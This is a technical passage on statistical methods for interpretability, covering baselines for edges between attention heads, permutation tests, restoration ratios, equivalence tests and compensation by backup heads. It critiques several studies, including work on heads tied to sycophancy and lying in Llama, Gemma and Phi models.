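Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so they can't use each other's output. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, which gives 12 × 11/2 = 66 ordered pairs of an earlier and a later layer. With 12 heads per layer, each pair of layers has 12 × 12 = 144 pairs of heads, so there are 66 × 144 = 9,504 candidate edges between heads.

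A receiver computes queries, keys and values from its input. The queries and keys together set its attention pattern, and it copies the values. A researcher can patch the input to one of these computations and leave the other two clean. Counting the three inputs separately gives 28,512 edges.

Published edge counts for the same model differ even more. Senthil Kumar counts 2,041 edges in GPT-2 small, while Méloux and colleagues count 32,491. Both include the token embedding, the final output and the MLPs (the other main component of each layer). But Senthil Kumar treats all the heads in a layer as one receiver, while Méloux and colleagues give every head three separate inputs. One per cent of all edges is therefore about 20 edges in the first study and 325 in the second.

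Measuring all 9,504 edges on 100 prompt pairs takes about 950,000 patched runs. A random sample of 500 edges takes 50,000, which is one reason to use a random-pair baseline instead of measuring every edge.

### Drawing random pairs and matching them

1. Fix the selected edges, the intervention, the test prompts and the statistic, such as the mean edge effect.
2. For each selected edge, list the unselected pairs whose sender and receiver are in the same two layers and whose own head effects are close to those of the selected heads.
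3. Draw one pair from each list, measure the drawn edges on the same prompts, and compute the statistic.
4. Repeat this many times and compute the p-value as for random heads.

Without the match on head effects, every edge between two strong heads looks special. Suppose one head in ten is strong, with strength 1, and the others have strength 0.1. Suppose also that an edge's effect is simply 0.1 × sender strength × receiver strength, so that no two heads have a special connection:

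| Sender and receiver | Share of random pairs | Edge effect |
|---|---|---|
| Both strong | 1% | 0.100 |
| One strong, one weak | 18% | 0.010 |
| Both weak | 81% | 0.001 |

Any edge between two strong heads has an effect of 0.100, which is 28 times the random-pair average of 0.0036 and in the top 1%. Random pairs of equally strong heads would also have an effect of 0.100, so the apparent connection would disappear.

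Matching leaves few pairs for comparison. If a researcher matches each head to the three heads in its layer with the closest effects, there are four candidates for each end of the connection and 4 × 4 = 16 pairs, including the selected edge. The smallest possible p-value is then 1/16, or about 0.06. Allowing matches from neighbouring layers or testing several selected edges together enlarges the pool.

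A head's own effect is also an imperfect guide to the strength of its edges. L9H9 in GPT-2 small has a large effect because it writes the right name directly to the output, which says little about its connections to later heads. If all 144 edges between two layers are available, the researcher can work out what each edge should be from the others:

expected effect = (mean of the sender's other edges × mean of the receiver's other edges) / mean of the edges that involve neither

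If these means are 0.020, 0.030 and 0.010, the expected effect is 0.060. An observed effect of 0.30 would be five times what we'd expect from the two heads' general strength. The formula reproduces every value in the invented table, but it works only when the means are clearly above zero.

In *Patch-Effect Graph Kernels for LLM Interpretability*, Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri (2026) compared selected edges with random ones in GPT-2 small. Their edges connect positions in the residual stream instead of heads. They ranked edges on 50 prompts for each way of changing the prompt, then measured 50 edges per group on 50 other prompts. One ranking used the correlation between the two positions' patching effects across prompts, and the other used a version of it that removes shared causes. The edges selected by the two rankings scored 0.373 and 0.305 on how strongly the first position influences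 the second, compared with 0.122 for random edges and 0.102 for low-ranked ones.

Even on new prompts, the threefold advantage over random edges may come partly from positions with stronger individual effects, because the random edges were not matched on those effects. Results varied more for mediation, which measures whether restoring the second position adds to the effect of restoring the first and is closer to what "connection" usually means.

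### Edges that share a head

If a sender writes something important, all its edges tend to have large effects, so ten edges from one sender carry less information than ten edges between twenty different heads. The variance inflation formula for prompts that share a template, 1 + (m − 1)r, also applies here. If every pair of the ten edges has a correlation of 0.5, their mean has 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 times the variance of a mean of ten independent edges. The ten are then equivalent to about 1.8 independent edges, and adding more edges from this sender with the same correlation could not raise that number above two.

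If the selected edges share a sender but the random pairs are drawn independently, the null distribution is too narrow by a factor of √5.5 ≈ 2.3. By the normal approximation, a one-sided test at the 5% level would then give a false positive about 24% of the time.

The remedy is to permute head identities within each layer and look up the edges again under the new identities. For example:

| Selected edge | After one permutation |
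|---|---|
| L5H1 → L8H3 | L5H7 → L8H0 |
| L5H1 → L8H6 | L5H7 → L8H9 |
| L5H1 → L9H2 | L5H7 → L9H4 |

In both columns, one sender in layer 5 feeds two heads in layer 8 and one in layer 9, so the null distribution includes the dependence from sharing a head. The model doesn't have to run again if the researcher has already measured every edge the permutations can reach. To match on strength as well, the researcher permutes only among heads with similar effects within a layer.

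There are 12 × (12 × 11) × 12 = 19,008 different results for these three edges, but only 12 possible senders. If the effects depend entirely on the sender, one permutation in 12 keeps the real sender and ties with the observed value, so the p-value cannot fall much below 0.08. It can be smaller only if the selected edges have several different senders or the effects also depend on the receiver.

The same permutation can test whether two tasks use the same edges. Pandey measured 275 edges in Gemma-2-2B and found that their effects in sycophancy and in judging false statements correlated at 0.993. For three kinds of lying or agreeing, the correlations between tasks were at least 0.973 on 216 shared edges. A standard p-value for such a correlation assumes that the edges are independent. Permuting head identities in one task's table while leaving the other unchanged avoids this assumption. Social-network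 researchers call this the quadratic assignment procedure.

A few strong edges can also produce a very high correlation. Suppose 20 of 275 edges have large effects in both tasks, varying by 10% around their mean, and the other 255 have effects near zero. The overall correlation is then about 0.99 even if the two tasks rank the 20 strong edges in unrelated orders. This would show that the tasks share their strong edges, which is important, but not that they rank those edges similarly. Reporting the correlation among the strong edges alone would help test the second claim.

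### Restoration ratios

Pandey also compares edges from two groups of senders: heads that ranked near the top for both tasks ("shared" heads) and all other heads. Restoration is the share of the clean-minus-changed gap that patching closes, and the restoration ratio is the mean restoration for shared senders divided by that for the others. These are six of his 13 results:

| Model | Task | Ratio | 95% interval |
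|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | Instructed lying | 3.6 | 1.9 to 6.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Sycophancy | 4 | 1.2 to 8.4 |
| Phi-4 | Instructed lying | 540 | 350 to 908 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Instructed lying | 6 | 3.4 to 10 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | False statements | 1,732 | 1,417 to 2,194 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Sycophancy | 2,248 | 1,252 to 4,832 |

All 13 intervals exclude 1. However, the comparison doesn't match the senders on strength. Pandey picked the shared heads because they write large differences to the residual stream, so larger edge effects are expected, as in the invented table of strong and weak heads. For Llama, Pandey measured only each head's direct effect on the output, because patching connections between heads took too much compute in a model with 5,120 heads.

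The intervals are hard to interpret because he does not say what he resampled. In his statistical protocol, he lists "2,000 paired resamples" for all bootstrap intervals, which suggests he resampled prompts. If so, the intervals show how much the ratio would vary with different prompts and the same heads. If he resampled edges, the intervals would describe variation between edges and would probably be too narrow, because edges that share a head are not independent.

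The very large ratios come from very small denominators. In Phi-4, shared senders restored 90% to 102% of the gap across the three tasks. If that is the numerator, a ratio of 540 means that the other senders restored about 0.2%. If they had restored 0.1%, the ratio would have doubled, even though the difference between the groups would have changed by only about 0.1 percentage points.

A small denominator can still be stable if it is many standard errors from zero. For false statements in Llama-3.3-70B, the upper end of the interval is only 1.5 times the lower, so the denominator probably stays well away from zero in the resamples. But because the denominator is so small, comparisons between ratios are uninformative. If the shared heads closed the whole gap in both tasks, ratios of 1,732 and 2,248 would mean that the other heads closed 0.058% and 0.044% of it.

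A mean near zero can also hide large effects that cancel. Suppose four edges from other heads restore 0.20, −0.18, 0.10 and −0.11 of the gap. Their mean is 0.0025, so a shared mean of 0.90 gives a ratio of 360. Dividing by their mean absolute effect, 0.15, gives a ratio of about 6. The ratio of 360 makes the other heads look inactive, even though they have large effects in both directions.

Pandey gives a similar warning about another measure. Restoring a single head in a version of Phi-4 with all heads removed raised its rate of sycophantic agreement to 41%, which is 41 times the original model's rate because the original was only 1%. He recommends the change in the rate as the headline figure. For edges, the equivalent is to report both group means and the difference between them, with an interval for the difference.

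### Comparing weights with random rotations

Some methods look for edges in the model's weights without running any prompts. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, scores how well the directions that one component writes to match the directions that another reads from:

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

Here W is the sender's write matrix, R is one of the receiver's read matrices, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. C is 0 if the receiver reads none of the directions the sender writes to. For two heads, C is the composition score Elhage and colleagues introduced.

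The null hypothesis is that one side points in a random direction. If d is the number of entries in the residual stream, a random rotation gives C² an average of exactly 1/d. In GPT-2 small this is 1/768 = 0.0013, so C is typically about 0.036. Wang also derives the exact variance and converts each score to

z = (C² − 1/d) / √Var(C²)

Between 70% and 89% of head pairs had matches much stronger or much weaker than random rotation would give. A randomly initialised model is at the chance level, so rejecting the null hypothesis of random rotation mainly shows that training has organised the weights. This is similar to finding that a head's effect differs from zero, which is true of almost every active head.

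An empirical null is more demanding because it takes its centre and width from the bulk of the observed scores. Suppose most head pairs have z-scores around 1 with a standard deviation of 6. A pair with z = 10 is extreme compared with random rotations, but only (10 − 1)/6 = 1.5 standard deviations above the typical pair. Wang takes this approach from genetics, where researchers screen thousands of genes at once. The method was designed for data in which most cases have no effect. When most pairs differ from chance, it instead tests whether a pair stands out from the other pairs in the same model.

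Neither null involves a task, and a prompt set may use few of the connections that the weights make possible. The weights can still be a good guide to where to look. The map placed all five of GPT-2 small's known induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, in one group of strongly connected heads. Removing that group reduced the model's ability to copy from earlier text by 94.7%. Showing which connections within the group carry the information would require path patching.

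### Overlap between two lists of edges

When two studies or two models each produce a list of important edges, the simplest baseline is the overlap between random lists of the same sizes. If each list contains K of the N possible edges, the expected overlap is K²/N, as with heads. Two random lists of 100 from the 9,504 edges in GPT-2 small would share 1.05 edges on average.

This baseline is too easy to beat if both methods favour edges between strong heads. Suppose half of each list comes from the same 200 strong edges and the other half from the remaining 9,304. The expected overlap is then

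50 × 50/200 + 50 × 50/9,304 = 12.8

An observed overlap of 14 would be 13 times the size-matched baseline, but barely more than this one. A score-weighted baseline applies the same idea to every edge by drawing high-scoring edges more often.

In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) used a score-weighted baseline for small transformers that predict the next step of a formal proof. They extracted circuits from an ordinary model and from one trained with 75% of its weights fixed at zero. The overlap between groups of connections was low and sometimes close to the random baseline, so the two models may share little beyond a tendency for the same connections to score highly.

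Their lists of heads overlapped much more, but this depended on how the program handled ties. Suppose the same 30 heads tie for first place in both models and the program always takes the ten lowest-numbered heads. The two lists then match completely. If it chose at random among the tied heads, the lists would share only 10 × 10/30 ≈ 3.3 heads on average. When Sheng and Fu randomised the choice, the overlap fell sharply. Edge lists need the same check, particularly when many edges score zero.

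### Random circuits and unnecessary edges

A researcher can also compare a whole circuit with random circuits. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) build each random circuit by adding paths from the input to the output until it has enough edges. These edges form connected chains, unlike independently drawn pairs. The published circuits for the indirect-object and greater-than tasks reproduced the model's behaviour better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges.

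Removing edges gave a less clear result. In those two tasks, replacing every edge with its value from the changed prompt did less damage than replacing only the circuit's edges. Damage therefore doesn't always grow with the number of edges removed, and a partly patched model may behave worse than one that processes the changed prompt. The pattern disappeared with zero ablation.

The minimality test of Shi and colleagues asks whether a circuit contains edges it doesn't need:

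1. Remove one edge from the circuit and record the average absolute change in its score on the task.
2. Add a random path that contains at least one new edge, then remove one of the new edges and record the same quantity. Repeat this 1,000 times, or 10,000 times for the two circuits in GPT-2 small.
3. Count how many of these reference changes the circuit's edge exceeds.
4. Use a binomial test of the null hypothesis that the edge exceeds more than 90% of reference changes, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of edges tested.

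The null hypothesis here is that the edge matters, the reverse of the random-pair test. A small p-value is therefore evidence that the edge doesn't matter, and a circuit passes if no edge's p-value falls below the corrected threshold. Passing is easier with a small reference sample. For a circuit with 50 edges, the corrected threshold is 0.001. With 1,000 reference edges, the test flags an edge that beats fewer than about 870 of them, but with only ten, an edge that beats just five still passes.

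The reference edges come from random paths, so most of them probably connect weak heads. An edge that passes has a larger effect than most reference edges, but not necessarily a larger effect than other edges between equally strong heads. The measurement also differs from path patching in the intact model, because everything outside the circuit is already patched.

Shi and colleagues tested six circuits. Two came from transformers compiled from short programs, so the correct circuit was known, and both passed. So did a circuit for continuing repeated sequences. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits failed. Removing about 20% of the edges from the first and about 50% from the second had little effect on how well they reproduced the model. The result for the sixth, which completes variable names in Python documentation, is unclear. The main table lists it as passing, but the appendix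 lists it as failing, with fewer than half of its edges differing significantly from the reference edges.

Testing edges one at a time also misses backups, because when either of two edges is sufficient, the test marks both as unnecessary. Determining which edges are necessary requires testing combinations, and 13 edges already have 8,192 subsets. Senthil Kumar made this feasible by retraining models to concentrate a task in fewer edges. Of the 19 resulting circuits that were small enough to test every subset, 11 had no smaller subset that worked. Removing edges in pairs also revealed dependencies that single removals had missed. These results describe the retrained models, whose circuits may differ from those in the original models.

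## Judging non-significant results and claims of task specificity

Suppose removing a head lowers the logit difference by 0.03 on average, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.11. The interval includes zero, so the head may have no effect, but it also includes 0.10, which would be a substantial effect for one head. Whether such a result is evidence that the head matters little depends on how large an effect would have to be for the experiment to detect it.

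### The smallest detectable effect

A two-sided test at the 5% level rejects zero when the sample mean is more than 1.96 standard errors away from it. Sample means scatter around the true effect, and 80% of them lie above a point 0.84 standard errors below it. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true effect must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors from zero:

smallest detectable effect ≈ 2.8 × s/√n

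Here s is the standard deviation of the per-pair effects and n is the number of independent pairs. With s = 0.4 and n = 100, the result is 2.8 × 0.4/10 = 0.11 logits. The chance of a significant result rises gradually with the true effect, from 24% for a head with an effect of 0.05 to 96% for one with 0.15. Detecting an effect of 0.05 with 80% probability requires (2.8 × 0.4/0.05)² ≈ 500 pairs.

When pairs share templates, the corrected standard error replaces s/√n. In the earlier example of 300 pairs from 15 templates, this raises the smallest detectable effect from 0.08 to 0.21. A Bonferroni correction for testing 144 heads also replaces 1.96 with 3.58, which would raise a smallest detectable effect of 0.11 to 0.18. A head that is not significant after correction may therefore still have a considerable effect.

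Basavaraj and Kumar (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery*, report the smallest detectable effect next to their results. They trained small language models from scratch, with eight random seeds per version. In one version, each head could remove the part of its output that points along its own value vector. In a control, each head could instead remove the part along a fixed arbitrary direction. The control's loss was 0.0011 nats higher than that of unmodified models (95% interval −0.0003 to 0.0024, p = 0.197). Using a multiplier of 2.9, they calculated a smallest detectable effect of 0.0022 nats, twice the observed difference. With only eight seeds, the multiplier should be about 3.3, which gives 0.0024 nats.

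The null result is therefore only weak evidence that the arbitrary removal does nothing. But removing the own-value part lowered the loss by 0.0029, and the control's interval excludes a reduction of that size, so there is good evidence that the arbitrary removal doesn't give the same benefit.

### Testing for a negligible effect

To claim that a head's effect is negligible, a researcher has to choose a margin m, below which an effect counts as negligible, before seeing the results. The null hypothesis of an equivalence test is that the true effect is at least m in either direction, rather than zero. The researcher runs two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against −m and one against m, and claims equivalence only if both reject. This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval to lie entirely between −m and m.

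These invented results use a margin of 0.10 logits:

| Mean effect | Standard error | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Equivalent to zero? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.040 | −0.05 to 0.09 | no | yes |
| 0.05 | 0.040 | −0.02 to 0.12 | no | no |
| 0.02 | 0.008 | 0.01 to 0.03 | yes | yes |
| 0.15 | 0.040 | 0.08 to 0.22 | yes | no |

The second row is inconclusive, as are many published null results. In the third row, the head has a real effect, but it is too small to matter. Even a head with no effect can fail the test if there are too few pairs. With s = 0.4, such a head passes 61% of the time with 100 pairs, and it takes about 137 pairs to raise that to 80%.

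The margin should depend on the claim being tested. If the question is whether a head belongs with the known name-copying heads, a tenth of those heads' average effect is a defensible margin.

Pandey set a margin in advance for a related question. He trained two models to agree less with users who are wrong, then checked whether a classifier fitted to sycophancy prompts still recognised false statements. He measured this with AUROC, the probability that the classifier ranks a false statement above a true one. It fell from 0.844 to 0.836 in Mistral-7B and from 0.674 to 0.648 in Gemma-2-2B. He concluded that the scores were equivalent because both changes were below the 0.05 margin and the intervals overlapped.

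Neither condition is an equivalence test. Wide intervals overlap more easily, so this rule is easier to satisfy with small samples. With 100 true and 100 false test statements, the standard error of Gemma's score is about 0.04. The 90% interval for its drop of 0.026 would fit inside the margin only if the scores before and after training correlated at about 0.93 or more across samples.

### Three causes of a null result

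A head that matters can give a null result for at least three reasons, and each calls for a different remedy:

| Cause | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Too few pairs | The interval extends beyond the margin | More independent pairs |
| Metric at its limit | Almost every answer is the same with and without the head | Logit difference instead of a rate |
| Other components compensate | The head writes a lot to the output, but removing it changes little | Hold later components at their intact outputs, or remove the suspected backups too |

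A metric at its limit can hide change in only one direction. Qwen3-8B agreed with the wrong user on every held-out prompt, and Pandey attributes the lack of change after mean-ablation to this ceiling. But a rate of 100% can still fall, and zeroing the shared heads lowered it by 61 points. He also attributes a rise of only 3 points in Llama-3.3-70B to its low starting rate of 3.5%. But that rate had room to rise, and removing the sycophancy direction from the residual stream raised it by 27 points.

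### How other components compensate

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablate one attention layer of a language model, a later layer appears to compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extends this to single heads on general text. It finds that the repair is imperfect, noisy and different from head to head, so researchers can't correct ablation effects for it with a fixed factor.

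In the indirect-object task, GPT-2 small has three main name-copying heads and eight documented backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the three main heads changes the margin between the names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Removing them together with the backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

*Copy Suppression* (2023) gives a way to see which heads make up for the loss. For each later head c, the researcher records its contribution to the logit difference before the ablation, x_c, and after it, y_c. The head's share of the repair is

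(y_c − x_c) / Σ(y_i − x_i)

where the sum covers all later components. Suppose one head's contribution rises from 0.1 to 0.7, another's from −0.8 to −0.2, and the rest don't change. Each then supplies half of the repair, although the second head never supports the right answer and only opposes it less.

Gong and colleagues look for heads that become important after the main heads are removed. They score each candidate by the size of its ablation effect with the main heads removed, minus its size with them present. This score ranked a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, against 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed 16 other sets of three heads, matched to the main heads in damage, in how far they shifted the output, and in depth, the figure fell to about 40%. The score therefore reflects which heads are missing rather than how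 badly the model is damaged. However, a head whose contribution changes from −0.5 to 0.5 would score near zero, because its effect is the same size before and after, even though it compensates for a full logit.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that backups switch on at all. They studied how models judge statements true or false, and varied the signal in a few important neurons in steps. A dose λ of 1 is the intact signal, 0 is no difference between true and false, and −1 is the signal from the opposite statement. They propose that each later component contributes

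E(λ) = own + γλ

with a fixed slope γ that is already present in the intact model. If own = 0.4 and γ = −0.4, the component contributes nothing at λ = 1 and 0.4 at λ = 0. It would look like a dormant backup that woke up, though it follows the same straight line throughout.

Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses explained 65% to 91% of the variation at doses between them, depending on the model. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that other smooth curves might fit as well. On the name task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule, all with negative slopes.

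On their account, swapping in a head's output from the opposite prompt is a dose of −1, while the doses for zero and mean ablation depend on the data. If a swap has an effect and mean ablation has none, the reason may simply be that the doses differ.

### Fifty-seven heads in Llama-3.1-70B

Pandey found 57 heads in Llama-3.1-70B that ranked near the top for both sycophancy and false statements. Replacing their outputs with averages raised agreement with wrong users by 3.5 percentage points (95% interval −10 to +17; p = 0.87 after Benjamini-Hochberg correction). Patching the same set changed the logit difference by −0.74 (corrected p = 0.017). He concludes that the heads are sufficient to influence the answer but that redundant pathways compensate for their loss.

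The patching result supports the first half of the claim, because it shows that the output of these heads can change the model's answer. The second half requires evidence that the ablation had little effect, and the confidence interval is too wide to provide it. Its half-width of 13.5 points implies a standard error of about 6.9, so an effect would have to be about 19 points to be detected 80% of the time. When he removed the sycophancy direction from the residual stream instead, the rate rose by 10.5 points, which he counts as a success. If the ablation had a true effect of that size, it would have been significant only a third of the time.

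Mean-ablation may have had a non-significant effect because it changes the heads' signal less than patching does. If the average output lies halfway between the two conditions, mean-ablation moves the signal only half as far. A floor or ceiling in the metric doesn't explain the result, since the intact model's rate was 39%. The small number of heads doesn't explain it either, because patching the same heads, about 1.1% of the total, had an effect.

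There may even be an effect in the unexpected direction. Mean-ablation, another measure of whether the model needs the heads, gave −5.2%, compared with 0.1% for random heads (p = 1.0). As with Llama-3.3-70B, that p-value suggests that nearly every resample was negative.

Redundancy remains plausible, particularly since mean-ablation had clear effects in three smaller Gemma models. But the only two 70B models tested share the same base weights. Detecting a change of 5 points would take about 15 times as many prompts, though measuring the logit difference would probably take fewer. If the effect then proved negligible, repeating the ablation with later components fixed at their outputs from the intact model would show whether they had been compensating.

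### Specificity as one quantity

A head is specific to a task if removing it does more damage there than elsewhere. The quantity to test is

specificity = mean effect on the target task − mean effect on the control task

As in the comparison of chosen and control heads, a significant effect on the target task and a non-significant one on the control task do not establish that the two effects differ. A bootstrap for task specificity resamples the two sets of prompts separately, unless each target prompt has a matching control prompt.

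Basavaraj and Kumar's training experiment had the same pattern, with a significant change for one version (p = 0.0023) but not for the other (p = 0.197). They point out that these results don't compare the versions with each other, and they also tested the difference directly. It was −0.0040 nats (p = 0.0018), so the benefit did depend on the direction.

Huang used addition as the control task to test the specificity of the five copying heads. In the first run, specificity was 0.139 nats. Since the copying effect was 0.412, the same heads lowered the log-probability of the right sum by about 0.273, two-thirds as much. Random sets of five heads had a mean specificity of 0.011, and the middle 90% lay between −0.130 and 0.163. About 77 of the 1,000 sets matched or exceeded 0.139, which gives p = 0.078.

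A larger run with 500 examples per task, which Huang had committed to reporting whatever the outcome, gave a specificity of 0.056 (p = 0.274). In DistilGPT2, the heads selected by the same procedure had a specificity of 0.492 (p = 0.001). Their effect was 0.586 on copying but only about 0.09 on additions.

Adding prompts barely increases the power of this test, because most of the variation between random sets of heads remains. The informative change in the larger run is the fall in the estimate. Huang gives no confidence interval for either specificity estimate, so it is unclear whether different prompts could explain the fall. The results justify claiming that the selected heads are task-specific, relative to additions, in DistilGPT2, but leave open whether they are in GPT-2 small.

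Using additions as the control also causes two problems. First, GPT-2 small solved none of them, so the effect there is a change in the probability of an answer the model doesn't give. Second, a head that shifts the right answer's logit equally on both tasks would seem to matter more for additions, because a small rise in the logit raises the log-probability by 1 − p times as much, where p is the answer's probability. This factor is about 0.56 at the average log-probability for copying and almost 1 for additions. A control task that the model performs about as well as the target would avoid both problems.

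### Comparing an edit with a harmless rewording

Changing a true statement into a false one also changes its words, and a model may respond to any change in wording. The effect of making the statement false should therefore be larger than the effect of rewording it without changing its meaning.

Yang and colleagues make this comparison in their tests of medical questions. For each question, they write one version with the targeted edit and one with a harmless rewording that changes about the same share of tokens. The shares need to match because rewording more tokens can change more answers. On whether a patient can manage at home, rewording 5% of the tokens changed 6% of a model's answers, and rewording 60% changed 14%.

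The paired bootstrap resamples whole cases, keeping the original, edited and reworded versions of each case together. In the smaller of two models, the gender swap changed 14.9% of the answers and the rewording changed 14.1% (p = 0.272 for the difference). This p-value implies a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the true difference could still be 3 points. In the larger model, the shares were 7.4% and 6.0% (p = 0.038). In a second set of medical cases, only 5 of 120 tests of gender and style edits were significant after correction.

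Yang and colleagues interpret their null results as "indistinguishable from the rewording" rather than "no effect". A rewording may shift the meaning slightly, making the targeted edit's effect harder to detect. Counting changed answers also misses shifts that don't cross the decision threshold. For example, changing the gender in short biographies to female lowered Qwen3-32B's log-odds of choosing "professor" over "nurse" by about 0.5, but gender swaps changed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than the rewording did.

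The same design works for a head. The researcher patches in the head's output at the last token, first from the false version of a statement and then from a rewording of the true one, and computes for each fact i

c(i) = |effect of patching from the false version| − |effect of patching from the rewording|

The averages use absolute values because rewording has no expected direction of effect. If the average is 0.40 for falsehood and 0.35 for rewording, the head responds to new wording almost as strongly as it appears to respond to falsehood. A bootstrap over whole facts then tests whether the 0.05 difference is larger than the choice of facts could produce.
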